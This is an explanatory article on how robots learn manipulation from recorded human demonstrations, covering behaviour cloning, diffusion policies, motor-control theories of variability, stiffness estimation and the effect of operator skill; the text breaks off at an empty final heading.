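# What robots learn from variable and tacit human movement demonstrations

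## How a robot learns to act from recorded human movement

Robot imitation learning is a way of programming robots by example. A person performs a task, sensors record the performance, and a computer fits a model that produces similar movements when the robot does the task alone. Engineers use it mostly for handling objects, because tasks like opening a bag or inserting a battery involve contact and bending that are hard to describe with equations but easy for a person to demonstrate.

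In much of this work, a person called the operator controls the robot from a distance or through a device such as a headset, a hand controller or a second arm. This is called teleoperation. Each recorded performance is a demonstration. Training produces a policy, a model that takes in what the robot observes and outputs its next actions. Collections of demonstrations have become very large. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) drew on more than 200,000 hours of data collection across more than 20,000 tasks.

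Recordings of human movement capture the task along with the operator's preferred route and speed, small tremors, hesitations, and workarounds for awkward equipment. They also capture the effects of tacit knowledge, which a person uses in acting but cannot fully put into words. Which of these the robot learns depends first on how the movements are recorded and how the robot is trained.

### From the operator's hand to a stored pair

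*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) describes ALOHA, a two-armed system that Zhao, Kumar and colleagues built for under $20,000. The operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand. Two larger "follower" arms copy the leaders' joint angles and do the work, while four webcams film the scene from the front, from above and from the followers' wrists. Fifty times a second, the computer stores an observation paired with an action. The observation is the four images plus the followers' current joint positions. The action is a list of 14 numbers, the leaders' joint positions.

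By storing the leaders' positions as the actions instead of the followers', Zhao and colleagues kept information about how hard the operator squeezed. When the operator closes a gripper on a battery, for example, the follower's fingers stop at the battery's surface, but the operator keeps squeezing, so the leader's gripper closes further than the follower's. A low-level controller in the motors converts that difference in position into force.

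In their experiments, a single performance lasted 8 to 14 seconds and gave 400 to 700 pairs, each recording what the robot sensed and what the operator commanded, but not why. For most tasks they recorded 50 performances. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest kind of training, in which the computer pools the pairs from all the demonstrations into one set.

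### What training minimises

Behaviour cloning means fitting the policy to this heap by ordinary supervised learning. Write o for an observation, a for the action stored with it, and π for the policy. The squared-error form of the objective is

loss(π) = average over all pairs of ‖π(o) − a‖²

Here π(o) is a single predicted action, and training adjusts the policy until its predictions lie as close as possible to the recorded ones. In the likelihood form, the policy gives a probability to every possible action, and training raises the probability of the actions that operators actually took:

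loss(π) = − average over all pairs of log π(a | o)

*Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that drive among pedestrians, gives likelihood as the objective for discrete actions and squared error as the objective for continuous ones. If the policy's probabilities must form a bell curve of fixed width centred on π(o), then −log π(a | o) equals the squared error times a constant, plus another constant, so both objectives have the same solution.

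The difference shows when people solve a task in more than one way. Imagine a robot that carries a cup across a table with a post in the middle. Half the operators pass the post 10 cm to the left and half pass it 10 cm to the right, and as the cup approaches, the camera image is the same in both cases. Call the sideways position x, with the post at 0, left at −10 and right at +10. A policy that always predicts x has an average squared error of

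½(x + 10)² + ½(x − 10)² = x² + 100

The loss is lowest at x = 0, the middle of the post, where it is 100. Passing cleanly on either side, as the operators did, gives a loss of 200. An uneven split barely helps. If 60% of the operators go right, the minimum moves to x = 2, which is still a collision for most grippers. With an even split, absolute error, which Zhao and colleagues used instead of squared error, is exactly 10 everywhere between −10 and +10, so hitting the post gives the same loss as clearing it.

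Now let the policy spread its probability over left, middle and right. If it gives one half each to left and right, the average log-probability of the recorded actions is log ½, or about −0.69, compared with −1.10 for equal thirds. A policy that puts everything on the middle gives the recorded actions no probability, so its loss is infinite. The half-and-half policy is therefore the best copy, and a robot that draws its action from it goes left on some runs and right on others. Maximizing likelihood gives this result only if the policy can represent two separate peaks, because a single bell curve would again center on the middle.

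Diffusion policies are of that kind. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) added random noise to recorded action sequences and trained a network to predict that noise, given the observation. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise over several rounds until a usable action sequence remains. Training still minimises a squared error, but the error is now in the predicted noise. In the post example, the random starting point determines which side the robot takes. A partly denoised sample that lies to the left is far more likely to have come from a left-hand demonstration, so the next correction moves it further left. The closely related flow-matching policies learn the direction from noise to the recorded action.

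Experiments confirm the arithmetic. In a simulated navigation task in *ABC* (2022), the demonstrations led to two different corners, with 1,000 trajectories for each, and plain behaviour cloning earned no meaningful reward when trained on both sets together. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes four simulated navigation tasks with several valid routes. The regression policy followed the invalid average route in all four and never succeeded. It also scored 0% on a real surgical robot that had to grasp tissue in one of two ways. Another policy in the paper had lost one of the two ways during training but still succeeded 85% of the time, since one workable way is enough to complete the task.

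It is less clear how often real datasets contain such a fork. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of distinct options per situation in five widely used simulation datasets and got values between 1.0 and 1.2, which means almost no forks. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow policies with regression policies of the same architecture on 28 benchmarks. The two performed about equally on most, with gaps only on a few tasks that demand high precision. Findings conflict on Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. Chi and colleagues show a diffusion policy going left on some runs and right on others from the same position, but Pan and colleagues sampled many actions at the block's line of symmetry and saw them all go to one side. Datres and colleagues' estimate for Push-T, close to 1, fits Pan and colleagues' result better. Averaging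 still fails wherever strategies split, but a diffusion policy's good score on a standard benchmark is weak evidence that it has captured several strategies.

### Errors over time, action chunks and larger models

A policy can also suffer from compounding errors. During training, every observation comes from a human performance. Once the robot acts alone, a small slip produces an observation slightly unlike any in the data, and the next prediction is likely to be worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound: a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert met can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. For a task of 500 steps and one error in 10,000, that is up to 25 mistakes, compared with 0.05 if errors did not compound. The worst case is more severe with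 continuous actions such as joint angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic policy grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the expert is consistent and the physical system is stable.

Ross and colleagues addressed this by running the policy, having the expert supply the right action for the situations it reached, and training it again. That process is slow and unnatural for someone holding a leader arm, so Zhao and colleagues instead had the policy predict the next k actions at once, as a chunk. The robot carries out these actions before, or while, the policy makes a new prediction. In simulation, average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions, which last two seconds. Chunks also keep a robot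 from choosing "left" at one instant and "right" at the next, and they can include a pause, which a policy without memory has trouble timing.

Lazzati and colleagues recently studied why chunks help so much. They tested policies that output one action at a time but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks, these delayed policies succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 89% for chunked policies and 69% for ordinary single-step policies. Part of the gain comes from using an observation made before the latest errors. On a harder assembly task, the delayed policy succeeded only 52% of the time, compared with 75% for the chunked policy. The researchers attribute the chunked policy's advantage there to a second effect. It learns to predict each action from many observations of different ages, so it works much like several models combined.

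Vision-language-action models add these pieces to a large pretrained network. The model in *Rho* (2026), for example, takes one or more camera views, a written instruction and the robot's joint state, and generates a chunk of future actions by flow matching. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained networks from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, each feeding the same kind of action module. On one set of simulated tasks, the largest network reached 87.8% success from 10 demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter network reached 85.6% from 50. On a real robot, the largest network plugged in a charger in 9 trials out of 10, compared with 4 for the smaller one. Larger networks made the policies quicker to learn from demonstrations, but the training objective stayed the same. Yu and colleagues froze the pretrained network and trained the action module on squared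 error, with the operators' recorded chunks as the target.

### Five parts of a recorded movement

What counts as correct is whatever the operator did, and that is a mixture. Take one operator from the post example who always goes left, and suppose that the cup needs 6 cm of clearance. The recorded movement then has five parts:

1. What the task requires: the cup must clear the post by 6 cm and arrive upright.
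2. The strategy, one of several workable ways to do the task: here, passing on the left.
3. Personal habit, a regular feature that the operator would drop without loss if circumstances changed: passing at 10 cm where 6 would do.
4. Motor noise, the variation between attempts that nobody plans: a few millimetres either way on each pass.
5. Compensation for the equipment: the video reaches the operator late, so the arm overshoots, stops and comes back.

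The extra 4 cm might be a habit, or it might be a safety margin that the operator would defend if asked. The recording shows 10 cm in both cases, and inferring the goal from the behaviour is a separate and difficult problem. The difference becomes visible only when conditions change. If a box on the left narrows the gap so that the cup must pass 7 cm from the post, the operator would steer closer to the post, but a policy that has learned "10 cm" has no example of doing so.

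As a simplification, treat the five parts as quantities that add up to the recorded action: a = r + s + h + n + c, for requirement, strategy, habit, noise and compensation. For any observation o, the policy with the lowest squared error outputs the average of the actions recorded with it:

π(o) = E[r | o] + E[s | o] + E[h | o] + E[n | o] + E[c | o]

E[h | o] is the average habit among the demonstrations that share observation o, and the other terms are read the same way. All five terms have the same weight, and nothing in the objective marks r as the part to keep. Noise drops out because it averages to zero. Two opposite strategies also cancel, which causes the collision. A habit that one operator repeats every time is kept in full. The habits of many operators blend into an average, unless the observation reveals who is in control, as the arm's position might if one person always starts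 high. A detour that the equipment forces on everyone at the same place is also kept. The likelihood form retains still more, since a policy that matched the operators' behaviour perfectly would also reproduce the noise.

In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, policies trained on demonstrations with added detours reproduced about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration). This may be because a detour in a regular place is easier to predict from a camera image than a sudden twitch.

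Neither objective includes success at the task. Han and colleagues note that the goals are only implicit in the behaviour, and Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, call the training objective a surrogate for success. The two can diverge because squared error gives an error the same weight wherever it occurs in the movement. A 5 mm error in open air adds as much to the loss as a 5 mm error at the mouth of a socket, where the clearance is only about 5 mm in the simulated insertion task that Zhao and colleagues used.

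## What repeated human movements reveal about their purpose

People are more careful in some parts of a movement than in others, whereas squared error weights every part equally. Someone who plugs in a charger ten times moves their hand across the desk along ten slightly different paths, but all ten end within a millimetre or two of the same place. If people generally move like this, a set of demonstrations contains more information than an average path, because the amount of variation at each point may indicate how much precision the task requires there.

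Research on human motor control gives good reasons to expect people to vary less in the parts of a movement that matter to the task, and some robot engineers use this pattern to decide where an arm should hold firm and where it should give way. But the reverse inference, that a part matters because people vary little there, is less well supported, because other things also make people consistent.

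### Why the same task produces different movements

Movements vary from one repetition to the next, even when the person is skilled. This is called motor variability. Krüger, Straube and Eggert (2017), in *The Propagation of Movement Variability in Time*, trace the study of it to an example by the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, in which a skilled blacksmith gets the same result with every blow although the movement keeps changing. Bernstein called this "repetition without repetition".

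In *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal*, Latash (2012) gives one major cause of variation between repetitions of a movement. The body has more moving parts than most tasks have requirements, so a fingertip can reach the same point with infinitely many combinations of shoulder, elbow and wrist angles. A person can use a different combination each time and still succeed.

Noise in the nervous system also makes repeated movements vary. The commands that reach the muscles fluctuate, and large commands fluctuate more than small ones, which researchers call signal-dependent noise. Fast movements need large commands, so they are less accurate. This may also explain why people reach so smoothly. Abrupt starts and stops take large, noisy commands, so among all the ways to reach a target in a fixed time, the smooth ones scatter least at the end. The noise is considerable. Togo, Kagawa and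 Uno (2016), in *Uncontrolled Manifold Reference Feedback Control of Multi-Joint Robot Arms*, simulated a three-joint arm and set the random error in each joint's torque at 22% to match the scatter of real people.

Noise of this kind should blur a movement about equally in all directions, Latash points out, and human movements do not scatter that way.

### When the errors of two joints cancel

Suppose a person moves one arm in a horizontal plane and has to point the forearm in a set direction. That direction depends on the sum of the shoulder and elbow angles, which must be 90 degrees. On average the person uses 45 degrees for each. An attempt with angles of 49 and 41 degrees succeeds because the sum is still 90. Another, with both angles at 46, is closer to the average posture but misses the direction by 2 degrees.

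Plot many attempts with one angle on each axis and they form a cloud. Along one diagonal of the plot, one angle rises as the other falls and the sum stays the same. Call this the harmless direction. Along the other diagonal both angles rise or fall together and the sum changes, so call that the harmful direction. Let the variance be 16 square degrees in the harmless direction and 1 in the harmful one. Then

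variance of each joint = (16 + 1) / 2 = 8.5, a standard deviation of about 2.9 degrees

variance of the sum = 2 × 1 = 2, a standard deviation of about 1.4 degrees

The forearm's direction varies less than either joint angle that produces it, because when one joint goes too far the other usually falls short (their correlation is −0.88). If the joints varied just as much but independently, the variance of the sum of their angles would be 8.5 + 8.5 = 17, a standard deviation of 4.1 degrees.

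*The uncontrolled manifold concept* (Scholz and Schöner, 1999) turned this idea into a method of analysis. The uncontrolled manifold is the set of all joint combinations that leave the result unchanged. For the forearm, it is the line on which the angles sum to 90. With a real arm, the researcher picks a result that the person might be controlling, such as the position of the hand, and writes down how it depends on the joint angles. The researcher then works out which small changes in the angles from the average posture leave that result unchanged, and splits each attempt's deviation from the average into a part along those changes and a part at right angles to them. Finally, the researcher divides each part's variance by its number of dimensions, because the two parts often have different numbers of dimensions. In Togo and colleagues' task, for example, the person had three joints to move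 and only the sideways position of the hand mattered, so the first part had two dimensions and the second had one.

Latash calls the two variances "good" and "bad" and divides their difference by their total. For the forearm that gives (16 − 1)/17, or about 0.88, while a round cloud would give 0. Good variance also has a practical use. In one experiment that Latash reviews, people who had practised quickly drawing and firing a pistol repeated the movement with a rubber band stretched across the elbow, and most hit the target at the first attempt. The band changed how their joints moved, but mostly in combinations that did not affect their aim.

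The analysis can show that a person keeps the hand's position steadier than the joints alone would suggest, but a researcher must choose hand position as the variable to test before measuring anything.

### Correcting only what matters

*A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (Todorov and Jordan, 2002) proposed that people use feedback to work towards the goal directly, and correct a deviation only when it interferes with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation gains nothing, takes effort, and can add fresh error because the correction is itself a noisy command. In older models of movement, the brain plans one desired trajectory and then tracks it. Tracking would correct every deviation, including harmless ones, so repeated movements would vary about equally in all directions.

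A stripped-down version of the forearm task shows the principle at work. Let e be the current error in the sum, and let u₁ and u₂ be the corrections to the two joints. A controller that dislikes error and effort equally, and looks only one step ahead, minimises

(e + u₁ + u₂)² + u₁² + u₂²

The solution is u₁ = u₂ = −e/3. When the joints are at 49 and 41 degrees, the error is zero, so the controller does nothing, even though each joint is 4 degrees from its average. When both are at 46 degrees, the error is 2, and the controller moves each joint back by two-thirds of a degree.

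Now add noise that nudges each joint independently at every step, with a variance of 8/9 of a square degree. In the harmful direction, the controller shrinks each deviation to a third before the next nudge arrives, so the variance settles at

8/9 × (1 + 1/9 + 1/81 + …) = 1

Nothing opposes the nudges in the harmless direction, so they add up. After 18 steps the variance there is 18 × 8/9 = 16. The noise was equal in all directions, but it produced exactly the cloud described above because the controller resisted it only in the other direction.

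An error that would ruin a movement at its end may be harmless earlier, while there is still time to correct it. Todorov and Jordan therefore defined redundancy through the "cost-to-go", the total error and effort a person can expect from this moment on if they act as well as possible. A deviation is redundant if it leaves the cost-to-go unchanged. For small deviations, they showed that the change in cost and the size of the best correction both depend on the same vector, which comes from the slope and curvature of the cost-to-go. When that vector is zero, the deviation does not change the cost-to-go and the best controller does not correct it.

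In Todorov and Jordan's simulations, the pattern of variation between runs depended on the task. In one, two points started 20 cm apart on a line, each driven by its own noisy actuator, with feedback that arrived 50 milliseconds late. When the task was to stop at the same place, wherever that was, the points always ended close together, but their meeting place varied a good deal between runs. When the task was to keep their midpoint at zero, the distance between the points varied more than their midpoint did. In another simulation, a point traced an S-shaped curve through two intermediate targets before reaching a final one. Its path varied least at the targets, especially at one they had made smaller. Their companion paper, *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), includes an experiment in which people's movements closely matched this prediction.

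Todorov and Jordan also proved that a controller's expected performance on a task gets worse if it must also stay near a set path. Togo and colleagues built a controller that avoids this. At each moment it computes all the joint combinations that would put the hand at the right sideways position and picks the one that needs the least torque and the smallest change in torque. They compared it with eight men whose hands followed a target 30 cm sideways over 5 seconds and were free to drift forwards or backwards. The controller matched both the men's good variance and their bad variance. It could do so because Togo and colleagues had specified that only the sideways position mattered.

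In principle, behaviour cloning can pass some of this selectivity on to a robot. An operator whose joints are at 49 and 41 does not steer back to 45 and 45, so the recorded actions don't contain that correction, and a policy trained on enough of them would learn not to make it. But the robot's motors pull the arm towards whatever position the policy commands, and in many robots they pull equally hard in every direction.

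### From agreement to stiffness

A robot arm's stiffness is how hard its motors pull it towards its commanded position, measured in newtons per metre of displacement. When the arm is 1 cm away from that position, the force is 12 newtons at a stiffness of 1,200 N/m and 4 newtons at 400 N/m. A stiff arm is accurate but may jam or break a part, while a soft arm yields to contact but may miss its target.

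Recordings of position contain no direct information about stiffness, so engineers have estimated it from how much repeated recordings vary. Calinon, Sardellitti and Caldwell published one such method in 2010. *Learning from demonstration with model-based Gaussian process* (Jaquier, Ginsbourger and Calinon, 2019) describes the reasoning as standard practice: people vary little in the phases that need precision, such as picking up an object at a specific spot, so a robot should track its path tightly there and loosely elsewhere. In the paper's example, five recordings of a handwritten letter B agree closely at the bottom of the straight stroke and spread out in the curves on the right.

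Khalil, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *VIDP*, have brought the 2010 method into a modern diffusion policy. Their system groups similar stretches of the demonstrations and calculates, for each stretch, the covariance matrix Σ of the hand's position. This matrix records how much the performances varied in each direction. The system then inverts it and finds its principal axes:

Σ⁻¹ = V Λ Vᵀ

The columns of V are the directions, and the entries λ of Λ are one divided by the variance in each direction, so a large λ means close agreement. The next step rescales each λ to the range of stiffness that the robot can use, from κ_min to κ_max:

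d = κ_min + (κ_max − κ_min) × (λ − λ_min) / (λ_max − λ_min)

K = V D Vᵀ

D holds the rescaled values d, and K is the stiffness matrix for that stretch. The two ends of the scale are set by the smallest and largest λ in the whole task.

If the stiffness limits are 400 and 1,200 N/m, consider demonstrations with a standard deviation of 4 mm at the point where they vary most and 1 mm at the point where they vary least. The variances are 16 and 1, so the λ values are 0.0625 and 1, and the arm's stiffness is 400 N/m at the first point and 1,200 N/m at the second. Where the standard deviation is 2 mm, λ is 0.25 and the stiffness is 560 N/m. The scale is relative, so the stiffnesses would be the same if every deviation were ten times larger. The most consistent part of any task therefore gets the maximum stiffness, even if an error of several centimetres there would be acceptable.

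The formula works poorly when the layout changes. If the hole moves between demonstrations, the hand's paths end in different places, so the variance near the hole is large and the arm would be less stiff where it most needs precision. Khalil and colleagues address this by describing each movement relative to landmarks, such as the starting pose and the hole. Relative to the hole, the last few centimetres of every insertion look alike. The system combines the descriptions by adding their inverse covariances, so the landmark around which the demonstrations agree most closely has the most influence. With a variance of 16 relative to the start and 1 relative to the hole, the combined variance is 1 / (1/16 + 1), or about 0.94. The system also separates movements that pass through the same place in opposite directions, which would otherwise look like one movement with a large spread.

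The system adds a stiffness value to the recorded action at each moment of the demonstrations, and the policy learns to predict position and stiffness together. Khalil and colleagues recorded between 307 and 333 demonstrations per task with a hand-held gripper, so the demonstrators were not controlling a robot. They compared the policy with two versions that kept stiffness constant. Each version had 20 attempts at each task.

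| Task | Stiffness learned from variance | Always 1,200 N/m | Always 400 N/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg into a hole | 16 successes | 16 | 3 |
| Fitting a band around a pulley | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| Routing a cable through three hooks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The arm succeeded in 45 of 60 attempts with the learned stiffness and in 23 of 60 with each fixed setting. In the peg task, the learned stiffness succeeded no more often than the stiff setting, but it lowered the peak forces. In the cable task, its average tracking error in successful runs was 8.7 mm, compared with 10.4 mm for the soft setting.

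These results support changing an arm's stiffness during a task, but they are weaker evidence that variance reveals what matters, because neither comparison arm changed its stiffness. An engineer's hand-written schedule, stiff near the hole and soft along the cable, might have done as well. Khalil and colleagues also had to choose the landmarks in advance, which they list among the method's limits. As in the analysis of joint angles, a person had already supplied some of the information about the task's purpose.

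### Running the argument backwards

The motor-control theory predicts the variance from a known goal, whereas the stiffness method infers the goal from the variance. That inference needs the extra assumption that people are consistent only where it matters. Even if they are always consistent where it matters, they may also be consistent where it doesn't.

Consider a hypothetical task with 100 short stages, 20 of which matter. People move consistently in 18 of those 20, but also in 24 of the 80 that don't matter. If consistency is taken as a sign of importance, 42 stages will seem important, but only 18 of them (43%) are.

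Habit is the most obvious reason for the other 24. The formula would make the arm stiff at 10 cm for the operator who always passes the post at that distance, even though 6 cm would be enough. The arm would then resist being pushed off its usual line. People keep to a personal speed with similar regularity.

Continued practice can make this problem worse. According to Latash, when people learn a new task, their bad variance falls faster than their good variance, so the cloud becomes narrower relative to its length. If they keep practising after the bad variance has stopped falling, the good variance continues to fall, possibly because they are settling on a solution that suits them for reasons outside the task. In the forearm example, a fall in good variance from 16 to 2, with bad variance still at 1, would lower Latash's index from 0.88 to 0.33. A very experienced person's habits may therefore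 look more like requirements than a less experienced person's.

The kind of practice seems to matter too. Latash describes a training study, unpublished at the time, in which one group never repeated exactly the same task. Their bad variance fell and their good variance rose, while people who practised one element at a time reduced both in proportion. If operators respond in the same way, recording the same layout fifty times in a row is a poor way to find out which parts of a movement can vary without affecting the task.

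Recordings can also agree because of the physical surroundings. A peg halfway into a hole cannot move sideways, so the recordings agree there because of the walls. The formula sets a high sideways stiffness whether the agreement comes from the walls or from the person's care. Khalil and colleagues' arm stayed stiff sideways during the insertion, and this worked about as well as being stiff in every direction. With a tighter fit, though, a 2 mm error in the predicted position would press the peg against the wall with 2.4 newtons at a stiffness of 1,200 N/m.

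### Consistency without correction

The minimal intervention account attributes low variance in a direction to feedback, meaning that people notice errors in that direction and correct them. Berret and Jean (2020) showed in *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* that low variance does not require feedback. People can also tense opposing muscles at once, called co-contraction, which stiffens the joint so that it moves less when noise disturbs it.

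Berret and Jean simulated an arm with two joints and six muscles that had to reach any point on a line. They computed all the muscle commands in advance, trading effort against scatter at right angles to the line, and gave the arm no information about its own position during the movement. The endpoints still spread out along the line and stayed close together across it, as they do in people. Berret and Jean call this a "no intervention principle" because the commands are not adjusted once the movement begins.

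In a simulation of a 40-degree elbow movement lasting 400 milliseconds, strong co-contraction reduced the scatter in the arm's final position from 3.4 degrees to 1.9, but took about 17 times the effort. People still use co-contraction, especially when their surroundings are unstable and feedback would come too late.

Evidence on which mechanism people rely on is incomplete. Krüger and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to reach for a ball while a tight blood-pressure cuff dulled sensation in the arm and shutter glasses blocked their view of the movement. The volunteers moved more slowly and coordinated their joints differently, but their final hand positions did not vary more. This fits the idea that people can plan accuracy in advance. The test was imperfect because the cuff only weakened sensation, raising the lightest touch that people could feel on the hand from about 0.5 to 1 millinewton.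 Berret and Jean suggest testing patients who have lost all sensation in the arm.

In Berret and Jean's simulation, low variance still indicated what mattered, because the planner had stiffened the arm to achieve the goal. If people do the same, a robot that copies their stiffness comes closer to what they do than one that copies their corrections. But co-contraction also increased when Berret and Jean made the noise larger or the surroundings less stable. An operator who tenses up because a control device feels shaky might therefore become more consistent in parts of the movement that are irrelevant to the task.

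### People also control things that seem not to matter

An experiment on grip suggests that high variance in a movement doesn't always mean a lack of control. *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables* (Rácz and Valero-Cuevas, 2013) describes how 12 people held a small object still between the thumb, index finger and middle finger for 68 seconds at a time while sensors measured the force of each fingertip. If all three fingers squeeze harder together, the object stays where it is, so the researchers counted changes in total grip as irrelevant to the task. If the thumb pushes harder while the two fingers ease off, the object moves, so they counted that imbalance as relevant.

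The amounts of variation were what the theory predicts. Changes in total grip made up about 90% of the variance, and the imbalance that moves the object made up 1 to 3%. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas then asked how each force changed over time. They measured the typical size F of the fluctuations within a window of length n and fitted

F(n) ∝ n^α

An exponent α of 0.5 describes a random walk, in which each change is independent of the one before. A value below 0.5 means changes tend to reverse, which indicates correction, and a value above 0.5 means they tend to continue.

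Over windows of up to 50 milliseconds, α was about 0.5 for the imbalance and 0.7 for total grip, so there was no sign of correction in either. Over a quarter to half a second, α fell to 0.1 for the imbalance, a strong correction, but was 0.5 for total grip. Over several seconds, α for total grip fell to 0.3, so people were correcting it too, but more slowly and weakly than the imbalance. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas present these results as counterexamples to the minimal intervention principle and argue for a continuum from weak to strong control.

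The two pieces of evidence are not equally strong. The lack of correction within 50 milliseconds reveals little about priorities, since voluntary reactions take longer than that. The slow control of total grip is more informative, but it may show that total grip was never irrelevant. Squeezing too hard is tiring, and squeezing too little drops the object. Todorov and Jordan's cost-to-go includes effort, so by their definition a harder squeeze is not irrelevant. The experiment does undermine calling a variable unimportant because it varies a lot, since a robot that let its grip force wander for that reason would eventually drop something.

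Another result from the same experiment supports the link between goals and variance. In half of the trials, a screen showed the total grip force, and people had to keep it on a target line. Total grip force then accounted for slightly less than half of the variance, down from about 90%. People held it steadier when it was part of the task, although practice may have contributed because these trials always came after the others.

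### A second signal, and the trouble with beginners

If variance alone cannot separate a requirement from a habit, another measurement might help. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Stiffness-Guided Basis Allocation in Dynamic Movement Primitives for Efficient Skill Transfer*, estimate how stiff a person's arm is from muscle activity and arm posture while the person guides a robot by hand. They combine this with the variance across demonstrations:

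score = sigmoid(β₁ k + β₂ (1 − v))

Here k is the person's stiffness and v is the variance, each rescaled from 0 to 1, and the sigmoid function maps the total to the same range. The model then describes the high-scoring stages of the movement in finer detail. Xu and colleagues use both signals because stiffness alone can also mislead, since some skills depend on staying loose.

The combination only partly helps with a habit that a person performs in a relaxed way. With both weights set to 1, a stage with low variance and a tense arm scores 0.88, and a stage with high variance and a relaxed arm scores 0.50. A relaxed habit, with low variance and low stiffness, scores 0.73, which is well above the lowest score and the same as a stage with high variance and a tense arm.

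A beginner might produce that last combination at the hardest part of a task. Latash notes that people facing a completely new task may show as much bad variance as good, with no useful structure in it. Steering a robot arm through a headset or a second arm is completely new to most people. A new operator may carry a plug across the table in nearly the same straight line every time, then fumble at the socket, arriving from a different angle on each attempt. The formula would make the arm stiff over the table and soft at the socket. Recording more demonstrations from the same beginner would measure that pattern more precisely but wouldn't correct it.

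## How operator skill shows up in the learned policy

Robots trained on beginners' recordings tend to do worse than robots trained on experts' recordings, even when both the beginners and the experts complete the task. A beginner plugging in a charger, for example, may carry the plug straight across the table and then fumble at the socket before getting it in. Experiments now show fairly precisely how much worse the robots trained on beginners do, and in what way.

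"Skill" here covers at least four things. Success rate is the share of attempts that complete the task. Speed is how quickly the operator finishes. Smoothness is the absence of abrupt changes in motion, which researchers usually measure as jerk. Consistency is how closely the operator's attempts resemble one another. A person can be good at one and bad at another. For example, a cautious operator may be slow but never fail, and another operator may make the same jerky detour every time.

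An operator's failure rate and speed affect training differently. Teams usually discard failed attempts, so frequent failures slow data collection more than they lower the quality of the data. Speed, however, is part of every stored action. At 20 recordings a second, a hand moving at 20 cm per second covers 1 cm per step, while a hand moving at half that speed covers 5 mm, and a policy trained on the slower hand learns the smaller steps.

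Smoothness is easy to compute from a recording but does not reliably indicate the quality of a demonstration. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) compares path length and average jerk with a new measure based on the frequencies in the motion. Path length and jerk tracked demonstration quality in some tasks and datasets but not in others, and the new measure did better throughout.

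### Consistency as a measure of skill

In *Consistency Matters*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how consistently people guided a robot's arm by hand. In the first of two studies, 24 people, most of them new to robotics, taught a robot to reach around a box and press nine buttons. Each person did three rounds of nine buttons on one day and three more one to three days later. For every recording, the researchers computed ten properties of the motion, including path length, jerk and joint effort. They then calculated the difference between each property's largest and smallest values within a round, and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the rounds into a consistent group and an inconsistent one.

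Suppose one person's paths measure 80, 82, 81, 83 and 80 cm, and another's measure 70, 72, 71, 73 and 95 cm. The ranges are 3 cm and 25 cm, so the second person counts as far less consistent, even though their average path is shorter (76 cm against 81 cm). Without the 95 cm attempt, both ranges would be 3 cm.

Sakr and colleagues trained a separate model on each round. Models from consistent rounds pressed the demonstrated buttons in 76% of tests, and models from inconsistent rounds in 24%. For new button positions, the figures were 63% and 22%. In the second study, 30 people taught another robot to carry a bottle under an obstacle without spilling. Models from consistent rounds scored an average of 0.79 for the demonstrated positions and 0.81 for new ones, while models from inconsistent rounds scored 0.25 and 0.49.

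These gaps are large, but consistency may not have caused them. The inconsistent demonstrations also had longer paths, more jerk and more effort on average, so the people who made them were probably worse at guiding the arm in several ways. In the bottle study, half of the maximum score depended on low jerk, low acceleration and keeping the bottle upright, so the scoring itself favoured smooth demonstrators. Sakr and colleagues call the link an association. They also accept that someone who reliably takes a longer path will score as consistent, so the measure can't distinguish a good technique from an unnecessary habit.

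Demonstrations can also be consistent given what the operator sees but inconsistent given what the policy observes. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 novices and four experts to steer a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box, with 100 attempts each and 18.8 seconds per attempt. They measured consistency as each person's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which avoids penalising operators with long paths just for having larger numbers.

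With an ordinary picture of the robot hand on the screen, six of the novices succeeded in 53.3% of attempts and the experts in 90.0%. Another six novices instead saw dots at the fingertips and joints, with the thumb and index finger highlighted. They succeeded in 73.5% of attempts, and their movements were the most consistent among the novice groups on four of five measures. Individual success rates varied widely (the standard deviation was 26 percentage points in the first group), so with six people per group, some of this gain could be chance.

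Which novice group's demonstrations produced the best policy depended on what the policy observed. Demonstrations from the group with the highlighted thumb and finger gave the worst policy of the three novice groups, at 46.3% success, when the policy observed a 3D scan of the scene and the robot's joint state, but the best, at 57.3%, when it observed the positions of the dots and two points on the mug. The two kinds of policy also had different network architectures, but that alone is unlikely to explain the change, because a third group of novices, who saw all the dots highlighted, gained at most 0.7 percentage points from the same switch. A skill score for the operator alone therefore doesn't fully explain how well a policy trained on their demonstrations performs.

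### Six operators with smartphones

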